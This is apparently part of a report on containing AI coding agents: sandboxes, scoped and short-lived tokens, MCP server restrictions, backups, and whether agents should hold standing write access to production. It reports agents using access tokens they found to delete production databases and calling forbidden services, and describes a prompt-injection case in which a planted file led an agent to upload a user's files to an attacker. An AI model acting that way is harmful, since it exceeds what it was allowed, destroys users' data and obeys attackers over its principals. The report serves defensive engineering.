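One way is to ask reviewers less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a model of a reviewer who gets tired to show that sending more actions to a person can make the outcome less safe. The paper didn't test this on people, but the falling catch rate in Anthropic's study is consistent with it. In Claude Code, a team can write a rule that forces a prompt for a particular tool even in auto mode. The shop could do this for the tool that writes to the order database and let the classifier decide on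 the rest. For strict control, Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode* recommends a different mode, in which people approve every call that isn't on the allowlist.

The few prompts that remain should state the effect in terms a person can check, which "Run this SQL?" does not. "Delete 340 customer accounts, 212 of which have orders from this year?" (the 212 is invented) would probably have stopped the mistaken clean-up of accounts without a postcode. To produce such a prompt, software first has to count the affected records, preferably through a read-only account.

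Reviewing an agent's code doesn't replace reviewing its actions. A colleague who reads a pull request sees the changed files, but not whether the agent also deleted branches while it worked. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, recommends that teams treat the two reviews as separate checks and that agents confirm the goal and its limits before they start.

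None of this helps at three in the morning unless somebody is on call. A headless Claude Code run in Manual mode refuses any call that would need approval, unless the team has approved it in advance. Before going home, the shop's engineer could give that approval by telling the agent to make whatever repair is needed when an alert comes in. But the engineer doesn't yet know what the repair will be, so they would be approving a goal rather than a specific action, as the user with the old branches did. For a change to the order database, the agent should either wake the engineer or prepare the repair and wait for approval.

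## Limiting what the process can reach

People and classifiers both let some harmful tool calls through. The damage such a call can do depends on what the agent can reach. If the agent's database account can't delete tables, a command to delete the order table fails, even if an engineer clicked "allow" and the classifier didn't block it.

### Shaping and bounding

Training, system prompts, instruction files and classifiers influence what an agent tends to do. Anthropic accepts that these safeguards will never be fully effective, because they depend on a model. Sandboxes and permissions, if set up correctly, limit what the agent can do regardless of what the model outputs.

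*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) compared a one-page file of rules with a gate, a simple filter that blocks forbidden requests to a mock service. Three coding agents worked with their permission prompts off. With the gate in place, they attempted something forbidden in five of 90 steps, three without the rules file and two with it, and the gate blocked every forbidden request. In 45 runs with no gate and a neutral file in place of the rules, the same kinds of request reached the service seven times.

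The rules file may have had some effect. In all five runs without it, OpenCode with a DeepSeek model found an access token in the project and used it. With the file, it tried to use a token only once, and the gate blocked the attempt. But the samples are small, and because of a script error, Dhuri never ran those tests with the rules file and no gate. The experiment shows that an agent may still attempt what the file forbids, but not how much the file helps.

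### File and network sandboxes

Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers terminal commands and any programs they start. By default, a sandboxed command can write only to the project folder and a temporary folder, and it can't contact an internet address until a person, or the classifier in auto mode, approves the address. The command can still read nearly everything on the computer, including files that contain passwords, unless the user lists those files as off limits.

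A sandbox has to restrict both files and the network. Anthropic points out that an agent with open network access could send out any key it can read, while one with unrestricted access to files could break out of the sandbox and reach the network anyway.

Users can easily overestimate what Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers. According to Anthropic's documentation, it is off by default and doesn't run directly on Windows. If it can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it unless a setting forbids that. The sandbox doesn't cover local MCP servers or Claude Code's own file tools. In the mode that bypasses permission prompts, sandboxed commands can contact any address that isn't explicitly blocked, unless the user or an administrator has locked the list of approved addresses. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* therefore warns that the sandbox alone isn't enough for unattended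 runs, and recommends running the whole Claude Code process in a container or virtual machine.

Some tools also don't work inside the sandbox. Most database programs can't connect because they ignore the proxy that carries its network traffic. The documented remedy is to exclude the command from the sandbox, and it then runs with the user's full access. At the online shop, the command most able to delete orders could easily end up running outside the sandbox.

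Other products differ widely. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, judged Codex's sandbox the most serious of the group in July 2026. OpenCode relied on permission rules alone.

Strict limits also make agents worse at their work. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve combinations of model and harness on 89 terminal tasks, first with no restrictions and then under increasingly strict ones. At the strictest level, the agents had no administrator rights, a short list of permitted internet addresses, and a mostly read-only file system. Every combination's success rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and its running cost rose, by 16 to 167 per cent.

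Seven of the 89 tasks required something the strictest policy forbids, which could account for up to 7.9 points of any loss. The other tasks could still be solved, but the agents often missed the solution. They tended to keep working until they ran out of time, or to finish with a wrong answer. Nobody had told them about the restrictions, so they learned of each one when a command failed. A team could list the limits in its instruction file, though the study didn't test whether that helps.

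An ordinary restriction can cause the largest loss. GPT-5.6 Luna's score in Codex fell from 71.9 to 56.6 per cent when the model lost administrator rights, and to 53.9 per cent when network and file limits were also added. Davidovich and colleagues tried each task three times and give no margins of error, so small differences between models mean little.

### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic has published the designs it uses to contain three of its products:

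| Product | Boundary | What a harmful command could damage | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | A temporary container on Anthropic's servers | The container, which lasts for one session | No access to the user's own files |
| Claude Code | An operating-system sandbox, if the user turns it on | The project folder | The user has to judge requests for exceptions |
| Claude Cowork | A virtual machine on the user's computer | The folders the user shares with it | A slower start, and less for security software to see |

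The table leaves out connectors, which can extend the damage in all three cases.

Claude Code's users are mostly developers, who can usually read a terminal command and judge whether it should run outside the sandbox. Anthropic reports that the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84 per cent, because commands inside it no longer needed individual approval. That figure measures convenience, not how many harmful commands the sandbox stopped, although people may well read the few remaining prompts more carefully.

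Cowork is for office workers, and Anthropic didn't want to rely on them to judge commands. Its virtual machine has its own operating system and can access only the folders the user shares. The user can share a folder as read-only, or let the agent edit files there but not delete them. The user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine, in the computer's own password store.

In the first version of Cowork, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and nothing outside was allowed to let a command escape. But if the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working. Anthropic moved the agent's loop outside so that it could still respond and help with the fault, but code the agent executes still runs inside. Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out, partly because some need to work with other programs on the computer. Administrators now have to decide which of those servers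 to trust, as they would with any other software.

Companies that monitor their computers for intrusions can't see what happens inside the virtual machine. Their security software runs on the user's computer, where the virtual machine appears as a single opaque process. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't live monitoring. A company that isolates its agents this way may limit the damage they cause but take longer to notice it.

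### Data that left through an approved destination

Cowork's network filter allows traffic to Anthropic because the product can't work without it. An outside report showed that an attacker could use this to steal files. A malicious file in a shared folder contained instructions, which the agent followed, to upload the user's other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The filter allowed the upload because the destination was on its approved list.

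Anthropic fixed this by making the filter reject any request to Anthropic's service that doesn't carry the session's own token. It also concluded that approving a destination grants the use of every function available there. For example, if the shop lets its agent contact the hosting company to read deployment logs, and the same address accepts requests to delete a database, the agent can send those requests too. Only the permissions on the token it uses with the hosting company can then prevent the deletion.

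The filter that failed was Anthropic's own code, while the standard isolation software in its products held up. A team that builds its own gateway for agents should probably expect that gateway to be its weakest point too.

### Credentials the agent can use but not read

An agent can't leak a credential that never enters its sandbox. When Claude Code runs in Anthropic's cloud, a proxy outside the virtual machine holds the user's GitHub token, and the agent works with a more limited credential. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that the proxy inspects each git operation, for instance to check that the agent is pushing only to the configured branch, before attaching the real token.

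On a laptop, Claude Code can give sandboxed commands a placeholder instead of a password. When a command contacts an approved address, a proxy swaps in the real value. The user has to list each credential to protect, because Anthropic supplies no ready-made list.

This stops theft but not misuse. If the shop's agent sends the hosting company a request to delete a database, the proxy attaches the real token and the request succeeds. The proxy could refuse the request only if it also checked what the request would do, as the one for GitHub does.

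Limiting the token itself is more reliable. Project tokens in Railway's *Public API* are limited to one environment but not to particular actions. Other companies also limit which actions a token allows. DigitalOcean's *database:delete* documents a permission for deleting databases that is separate from the one for viewing them, so a monitoring agent can have a token that allows only viewing. A company whose agent must work on its live service needs limits on actions, because a token that works only in production can still be used to delete production data.

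An expiry time mainly protects against forgotten tokens. If the token that the PocketOS agent found had expired, the database would not have been deleted. An expiry time gives little protection when the agent needs the token for its current task, because the agent can do damage before the token expires. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. Short-lived tokens also require a service that issues them, and long jobs can fail when a token expires.

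Many companies go further and put production in a separate cloud account, with logins that never reach developers' machines, so an agent on a laptop can't find them. This slows investigations, because developers can't look directly at the live system when something breaks. An agent may also still be able to change production through the deployment pipeline. Abdelwahab describes restricted environments on Railway, in which ordinary team members can't see settings or logs but can still deploy by pushing code. An agent using their GitHub access could deploy the same way.

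### Limits at the service

A sandbox on a laptop doesn't limit what a remote MCP server can do. If the shop's agent runs in a virtual machine that is sealed except for a connection to a remote server for the order database, it can still send queries to that server. The server runs them on another company's machines, with its own production rights. The virtual machine can only block or allow the connection. If it allows the connection, both deletions and counts get through, so any finer limit has to be set at the service.

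Supabase's MCP server has a read-only mode, which runs every query through a database user that can't write. This mode also disables the other tools that change anything, such as those that deploy code or pause a project. Project scoping confines the server to a single project. Without it, the server can reach every project in the organisation.

Supabase recommends both settings but leaves them to whoever sets up the connection. They are part of the server's web address, so the team also has to prevent the agent from editing that address. The token behind the connection may allow much more than the settings do. According to Supabase, a team that registers its own client currently has to grant write access to everything. Supabase's first recommendation is still "Don't connect to production". Read-only mode doesn't prevent leaks, and Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* calls prompt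 injection the number one concern even with that mode on.

Besides the read-only mode of GitHub's MCP server, GitHub's *Server Configuration Guide* lists options for choosing groups of tools or individual ones. GitHub (2025) introduced a lockdown mode for public repositories that shows the agent only content from people with permission to push code. This would keep out many planted instructions, since strangers' issues never reach the model, but it would also hide strangers' genuine bug reports, which are often the reason for connecting the agent.

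The large cloud companies let customers set rules for a whole organisation. Google Cloud documents a policy that blocks calls to any MCP tool not labelled read-only. Under the MCP specification this label is a hint, but here Google both runs the tools and enforces the label. The policy doesn't apply to other companies' MCP servers.

AWS's managed MCP server uses the caller's credentials, so the agent can do whatever the engineer's role permits. AWS marks requests that arrive through its managed servers, so an organisation can write a rule that denies some or all of them. Servers that customers run themselves don't add this mark unless someone changes their code, so by default an agent's actions look like a person's. The rule also wouldn't cover an agent that runs AWS's command-line tool in the terminal. If the role can't delete databases, though, neither the agent nor the engineer can use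 it to delete one by any route.

### Choosing servers and clients

By default, anyone who runs Claude Code can connect it to any MCP server. Anthropic's *Control MCP server access for your organization* explains how an administrator can restrict this by supplying a fixed set of servers, publishing a list of approved ones, blocking particular servers or turning MCP off. These controls don't cover connectors that come through the desktop app, which have their own settings. Anthropic checks the connectors in its directory against its listing criteria but doesn't audit the security of any server, so the administrator has to vet even a listed server before approving it.

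GitHub added similar lists for its customers in August 2026. GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* (2026) states that a list that is faulty or can't be verified blocks servers instead of letting them through. It also warns against relying on server names, because users can change them. The lists work in GitHub's Copilot products and in VS Code. Companies need a separate list for employees who use Claude Code.

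A service can also check which client is calling. Google Cloud's rules can block calls based on the client's identifier, so a company could allow only its approved coding agent. This helps keep out unknown software but doesn't prevent the approved agent from making mistakes.

Two research proposals from 2026 add checks for individual tools and calls. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) proposes that a server should present a signed statement before an agent may use it, and that the agent should then call only the tools on a fixed list. An agent with access to Gmail, for example, might search messages and write drafts but not delete a mailbox, even if the server offers a tool for that. In tests, the system refused every forged statement and disguised tool name, many of them generated by a language model. Metere works for the company that sells the system. The design doesn't limit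 what an approved tool does, so if the shop approves "execute_sql", the list won't stop a query that deletes the orders.

The second proposal checks each call against the permissions behind it. Liu's two designs blocked all 18 scripted violations in an earlier test, and Liu also tried them with live models on 24 tasks. A DeepSeek model carried out the attacker's goal four times without controls, but never with either design in place. The controls blocked all ten calls it made toward such a goal. A GPT model never attempted such a call.

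The controls also refused 40 calls unrelated to an attack, often because a date, a title or a channel name differed from the one in the reference solution. In 13 sessions the agent failed a task it had completed without controls. Some of the refusals may have been right, since a different date can mean a different result. But a team that used such a system would have to specify permissions in great detail and then spend time dealing with refusals.

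### Undoing a deletion

Delayed deletion and backups don't restrict the agent at all. They make some of its mistakes reversible.

Railway introduced the 48-hour delay for direct requests in *Changelog #0288* (1 May 2026), writing that a single command shouldn't be enough to wipe a production database. According to Abdelwahab, the delay now covers a volume's backups too. The drawbacks are modest. The host has to store unwanted data for two more days, and a customer who needs something erased immediately has to wait.

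The delay doesn't help if an agent deletes the tables but leaves the volume. To recover from that, the shop needs a recent backup protected by a credential the agent can't reach. With a nightly backup, the shop could lose up to a day's orders. Somebody also has to test restoring the backup occasionally, because it may turn out to be incomplete.

### Two ways to lose the orders

In both invented cases, the shop's agent is supposed to be working on the test site. In the first, which resembles the PocketOS loss, it finds an old token on the laptop and uses it to ask the hosting company to delete the volume that holds the live orders. In the second, it sends a query that deletes the order tables through a remote MCP server with write access to the live database.

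| Limit | Volume deleted with a token from the laptop | Tables deleted through a remote MCP server |
|---|---|---|
| A rule in an instruction file | May make it rarer | May make it rarer |
| Laptop sandbox that blocks the hosting company | Prevents it | Does nothing |
| Laptop sandbox that allows the hosting company | Does nothing | Does nothing |
| A placeholder in place of the token | Does nothing if the address is approved | Does nothing |
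| Tokens that expire within an hour | Prevents it, since the token is old | Does nothing |
| Tokens and servers limited to the test site | Prevents it | Prevents it |
| A read-only database role | Does nothing | Prevents it |
| An approved list of MCP servers | Does nothing | Does nothing if the server is on it |
| A reviewed pipeline as the only way to change production | Prevents it, unless a reviewer approves it | Prevents it, unless a reviewer approves it |
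| A 48-hour delay on deleting volumes | Shortens recovery | Does nothing |
| A backup under a separate credential | Shortens recovery | Shortens recovery |

The read-only role doesn't help in the first case, because the agent deletes the disk under the database without ever logging in to the database. In the second case the agent doesn't delete the disk, so the delay has no effect. A team that has studied only one kind of incident could easily choose the wrong protection for the other.

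Two of the limits would prevent both losses. The simpler one is restricting tokens and servers to the test site, which loses little when the agent doesn't need to work in production. The other, the pipeline, works only if it is the only route to production. If the shop introduces careful reviews but leaves an old token in a settings file, the agent can use that token to bypass them.

Even with the delay and the backup, customers would be unable to order until somebody noticed the loss and restored the data, although that might take an hour instead of days.

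These limits are harder to apply when the task itself requires dangerous access. The developer who lost 22 tables in July had asked the agent to repair the structure of a live database, and a read-only role would have blocked the repair along with the deletion. It is safer to let the agent make the change on a copy, then have a person check it and apply it to production. Supabase supports this with development branches of a database. But its MCP server puts the tool that creates a branch in the same group as the one that merges it into production, so a team that turns on the whole group also lets the agent do the merge.

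## Whether a coding agent should hold standing write access to production

Even with good technical limits, a team has to decide whether its agent should be able to change production at any time. The argument for allowing this is roughly that some valuable work requires the access, agents make no more mistakes than the engineers who already have it, the team can limit the damage from the mistakes agents do make, and its checks can keep up with the agent. If all of this is true, a team that refuses the access loses valuable work and prevents little damage.

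Anthropic comes closest to making this argument in public. In May 2026 it wrote that its developers are more productive now that Claude routinely has enough access to take down an internal service. It argues that the benefits lost by not deploying agents grow as agents take over work that once needed a person or a team. It says the balance now "tips heavily toward adoption, as long as products can be made safe".

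This statement concerns internal services, which Anthropic's own staff use and can presumably repair. Anthropic doesn't say whether the access stays in force between tasks, or whether the same agents could destroy customers' data. It also sells agents and gives no figure for the gain in productivity. But the statement is more persuasive than a recommendation to customers would be, because the company is describing a risk it takes with its own systems. Anthropic also doesn't think every model is safe to deploy, and in April 2026 it kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it judged the blast radius too high.

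### Does the work need it?

Incident response is the best example of work that needs write access, because a shop loses sales for as long as its checkout is down. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) wrote in July that agents could become "a powerful force multiplier for cyber defenders". The NCCoE, the NIST centre studying agent identity, gives deploying code to production as an example of what companies want agents to do.

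A reviewed pipeline can often do the same job without the agent holding a production credential. For most code changes, this seems to be a decisive objection to standing write access.

The case against direct write access is weaker for repairs that don't involve code, such as restarting a stuck server, clearing a full disk or correcting 340 customer records. A team can build reviewed scripts for these too, but only for the repairs it anticipates, so some work probably needs direct write access.

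That doesn't establish a need for standing access unless temporary access would come too late, and software can grant it in seconds. A credential service could issue a token when an alert starts and cancel it when the alert clears. Standing access is necessary only if the agent's tasks follow one another without a gap, or if the credential service is likely to fail in the same outage as everything else.

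### Do agents err more than engineers?

Anthropic claims that today's agents are less likely to fail than earlier ones, not that they are as reliable as engineers. Agents may be as reliable as engineers, but nobody has shown it, because there are no public error rates for comparing the two on production changes.

A team would need a long time to measure how often its own agents make destructive errors. In the invented calculation for the online shop, agents made 50,000 writes a year and one write in 100,000 was a destructive error. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate was no higher than that, the shop would need about 300,000 writes in a row without such an error, because 0.99999³⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. That would take six years, and the shop would have changed models many times by then.

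Supporters of standing access can fairly reply that nobody measured the engineers' error rates before giving them passwords, and it would be odd to require this only of agents. However, agents that err as often per write as an engineer would still be riskier if they made more writes. Suppose both make one destructive error per 100,000 production writes. An engineer making 2,000 writes a year would average one such error every 50 years, while agents sharing one credential and making 50,000 writes a year would average one every two years.

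Agents can also do more before anyone reacts. At the average pace Zhu and colleagues measured, ten agents make about 250 tool calls in ten minutes, and many of those calls could repeat the same mistake.

The higher total might still be worth accepting if the agents do 25 times as much useful work. If they only take over writes that engineers would otherwise have made, the total doesn't rise. The shop can also give each agent its own credential and cap its writes per hour, so that a run of errors stops at the cap. This makes the error rate less important, but only if the shop can recover from as many bad writes as the cap allows.

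### Can the team bound the damage?

Anthropic argues that "placing a hard limit on blast radius" often settles the question in favour of deployment. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, is more doubtful. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* argues that programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its privileges, but that a language model is "inherently confusable". A team should therefore assume that a planted instruction could do whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. If the system can't tolerate the remaining risk, David C concludes, "it may not be a good use case for LLMs".

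The same post describes a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. After reading a customer's ticket, the shop's agent could do only what the customer could do, such as cancel that customer's own order. A planted ticket would then be nearly harmless, but the agent also couldn't repair the checkout. The Record reports that the rule's author acknowledged it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

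Santos-Grueiro's tests suggest that other strict bounds have the same problem, since the completion rate was low under the narrowest permissions. A bound that made every kind of harm impossible would probably leave an agent able to do little in production.

But a bound doesn't have to prevent all harm. The shop might accept that an agent could spoil 200 orders in a day, provided staff could restore them from a backup by lunchtime. It shouldn't accept an agent that could erase the whole order history and its backups, or send every customer's address to a stranger. The premise is therefore true of some kinds of access and false of others, depending on whether the shop could afford to recover from the worst outcome.

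### Can checks keep up?

The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents' processes "can outpace human monitoring capability". According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the NCSC said in May 2026 that problems are harder to spot when an agent acts faster than people can review its actions.

Experienced users seem to have adapted to this. Anthropic found that they approve Claude Code's actions automatically about twice as often as new users do, but also interrupt it more often. They watch for signs that the agent is going off course rather than judging every step. This may work well for code edits, which users can reverse. It is little help against a deletion that takes nine seconds, and Anthropic expects it to work less well as people run several agents at once.

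A classifier is fast enough, but it misses some harmful actions. Anthropic also replies that "a tight perimeter also means you can relax oversight". That is reasonable, but it makes this premise depend on the previous one, because the team can't relax oversight much if the perimeter includes the live order database.

A better reply is that checks only need to keep pace with the few actions that could do serious harm. The Australian Signals Directorate says actions such as resetting systems or deleting critical records should wait for a person's approval, and that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need it. A person could probably keep up with so few actions. However, this reply gives up part of what supporters of standing access wanted, because an agent that needs approval to delete critical records doesn't have standing permission to delete them.

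### Three policies and three tasks

The argument works best for writes that are frequent and easy to reverse. A team could forbid direct production writes, so that the agent only proposes changes and a reviewed pipeline makes them. It could instead grant write access for one task and then withdraw it, or grant standing write access within technical limits.

| Policy | Night-time outage | Schema migration | Routine ticket update |
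|---|---|---|---|
| No direct writes | Safe, but somebody has to wake up | Best for most migrations | Impractical |
| Writes granted per task | Best for repairs planned in advance | Useful for long changes to data | Possible, with little benefit |
| Standing writes within limits | Works, but leaves access open all year | Poor, because the limits would block the work | Best |

Suppose the shop's checkout fails at three in the morning because of a faulty release. Without write access, the agent can find the release and prepare a rollback to the previous version, but it has to wake an engineer to approve the change. If this takes 20 minutes and the shop sells £600 of goods an hour at night (both figures are invented), the delay costs £200 in sales. A small shop could reasonably accept that loss to keep its agent from writing to production, but a hospital or a payment company might not be able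 to wait.

If the shop grants access per task, the alert triggers a one-hour token that lets the agent restart servers and roll back the last release, but nothing else. If neither works, the agent wakes the engineer. A standing token with the same permissions would not help the agent fix the checkout faster, unless the credential service was also down. With one such outage a month, the temporary tokens would be valid for 12 hours a year, compared with 8,760 for a standing one. The agent could still make a mistake during the repair, but an old token that a thief or another agent found would almost certainly have expired.

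The weak point of this arrangement is the alert. If enough false error reports could set it off, an outsider could choose when the agent received its token and also plant text for it to read. The shop should use a trigger that outsiders can't easily fake, such as a test purchase that its own software makes every minute. It also has to consider what else the release changed, because returning to the old code could make the outage worse if the release altered the database.

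A schema migration changes the structure of a database, for example by adding a column to a table. Migrations are rarely urgent, so the agent can prepare one on a copy of the database for an engineer to review before the pipeline applies it. Granting the agent write access to production only for the task would be less safe, because it could still do damage before access is withdrawn, as when the developer lost 22 tables during an authorised repair.

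Standing access is a poor choice here because an account that can change a table's structure can usually delete the table too. If the shop limits the account enough to prevent this, the agent can't do the migration. Some migrations include long changes to data, such as filling the new column for two million old orders in batches over a weekend. For that step, the shop could create a temporary account that can write only to the new column, so a mistake wouldn't overwrite any data that existed before the migration.

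Standing access makes most sense for ticket updates, such as commenting that a fix is ready for review or changing a ticket's status, because anyone can correct a wrong update. Atlassian's users already make far more of these writes through its MCP server than people could sensibly approve one at a time. The shop can give its agent a token that allows only comments and status changes in one project, with an hourly cap and no right to delete.

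Even so, the shop should check what a status change triggers. If closing a ticket automatically issues a refund, the agent can use its token to spend money. The shop could let the agent comment freely, provided no other agent acts on the comments, but require a person to close any ticket that involves a refund.

A team can set different policies for different agent actions. The shop's agent could have a standing token for commenting on tickets, receive a temporary one for a rollback, and never hold a credential that can change the order database's structure.

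### What official bodies recommend

The most detailed official advice is the joint guidance from Australia and four other countries. CISA (2026), the US civilian cybersecurity agency, helped write it and announced it on 1 May. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations never to give agents "broad or unrestricted access", especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They recommend temporary credentials that expire when the job ends, and human approval before any high-impact action. Until standards mature, they want organisations to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

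An organisation that followed this advice could let an agent update most tickets, but could hardly give it standing write access to customers' orders. Anthropic refers its readers to the guidance, even though an agent that can take down a service doesn't sound like a low-risk use. The agencies aren't entirely consistent either, since they also advise on approving high-impact tasks, and an organisation that used agents only for low-risk tasks would have little need for that advice. They probably expect many organisations to go further than they recommend.

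The NCSC's own advice tells organisations to start with small pilots and to consider whether they need AI for the task. The news site DIGIT quotes the agency as saying that an agent isn't ready if you "cannot understand, monitor or contain" its actions. The agency also wants a named human to be accountable for the access an agent receives.

On 20 August, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions, the NCSC published interim advice on sandboxing, human oversight and tightly controlled access. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance will eventually replace it. The advice also calls for an emergency shutdown so that staff can quickly "pull the plug", according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*. This could stop an agent that was corrupting orders one by one, though it can't reverse a deletion.

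NIST has so far asked more questions than it has made recommendations. In their February concept paper, Booth and colleagues ask how an organisation can establish least privilege for an agent whose actions "might not be fully predictable" when it is deployed. They name automated deployment pipelines as a possible use case for the project. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. The NCCoE has published a summary of the comments.

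A second NIST project would adapt SP 800-53, the agency's catalogue of security controls, to AI. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists separate sets of controls for single agents and for groups of agents, but both are still proposals. (The title follows a September 2026 executive order that tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) The only outline released so far covers predictive AI, which makes forecasts or classifications but doesn't act on them.

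OWASP, a non-profit community best known for its lists of software security risks, published a list for agents in December 2025. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) describes its ten entries. Standing access is most relevant to the second, tool misuse, and the third, identity and privilege abuse, which includes leaked credentials that let an agent work far beyond its intended scope. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* highlights "least agency", giving an agent only as much autonomy as a safe, bounded task requires. Least agency goes further than least privilege because it also limits how much the agent may decide for itself.

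*Agentic Security*, a slide deck from January (Sotiropoulos, 2026), advises against giving agents broad privileges or open-ended tools. It recommends tokens tied to one workflow, which supports granting access per task. It also recommends approval for each action, which is harder to defend because people readily approve routine prompts. The joint guidance, which reserves approval for high-impact actions, seems more practical.

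"Excessive agency" rose from sixth in 2025 to third in 2026 on OWASP's older list of risks for applications built on language models. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, quoted by OWASP (2026), says it is the risk on which expert judgement and real incidents agree most clearly. Bargury's advice is "to contain what a fooled agent can reach before it acts". Zenity sells security for agents, but the advice matches what the government agencies recommend.

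None of these documents binds a private company. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say their guidance is general material, not legal advice. Booth and colleagues leave each organisation to assess its own risks, and OWASP (2025) presents its list for agents as practical guidance. NIST's overlays could eventually carry more weight within the US government, because federal agencies must already apply SP 800-53 controls to their own systems. Companies do have other binding duties, including under their contracts. Data protection law in Britain and the European Union requires them to keep customers' personal data secure, whether an engineer or an agent has access to it.
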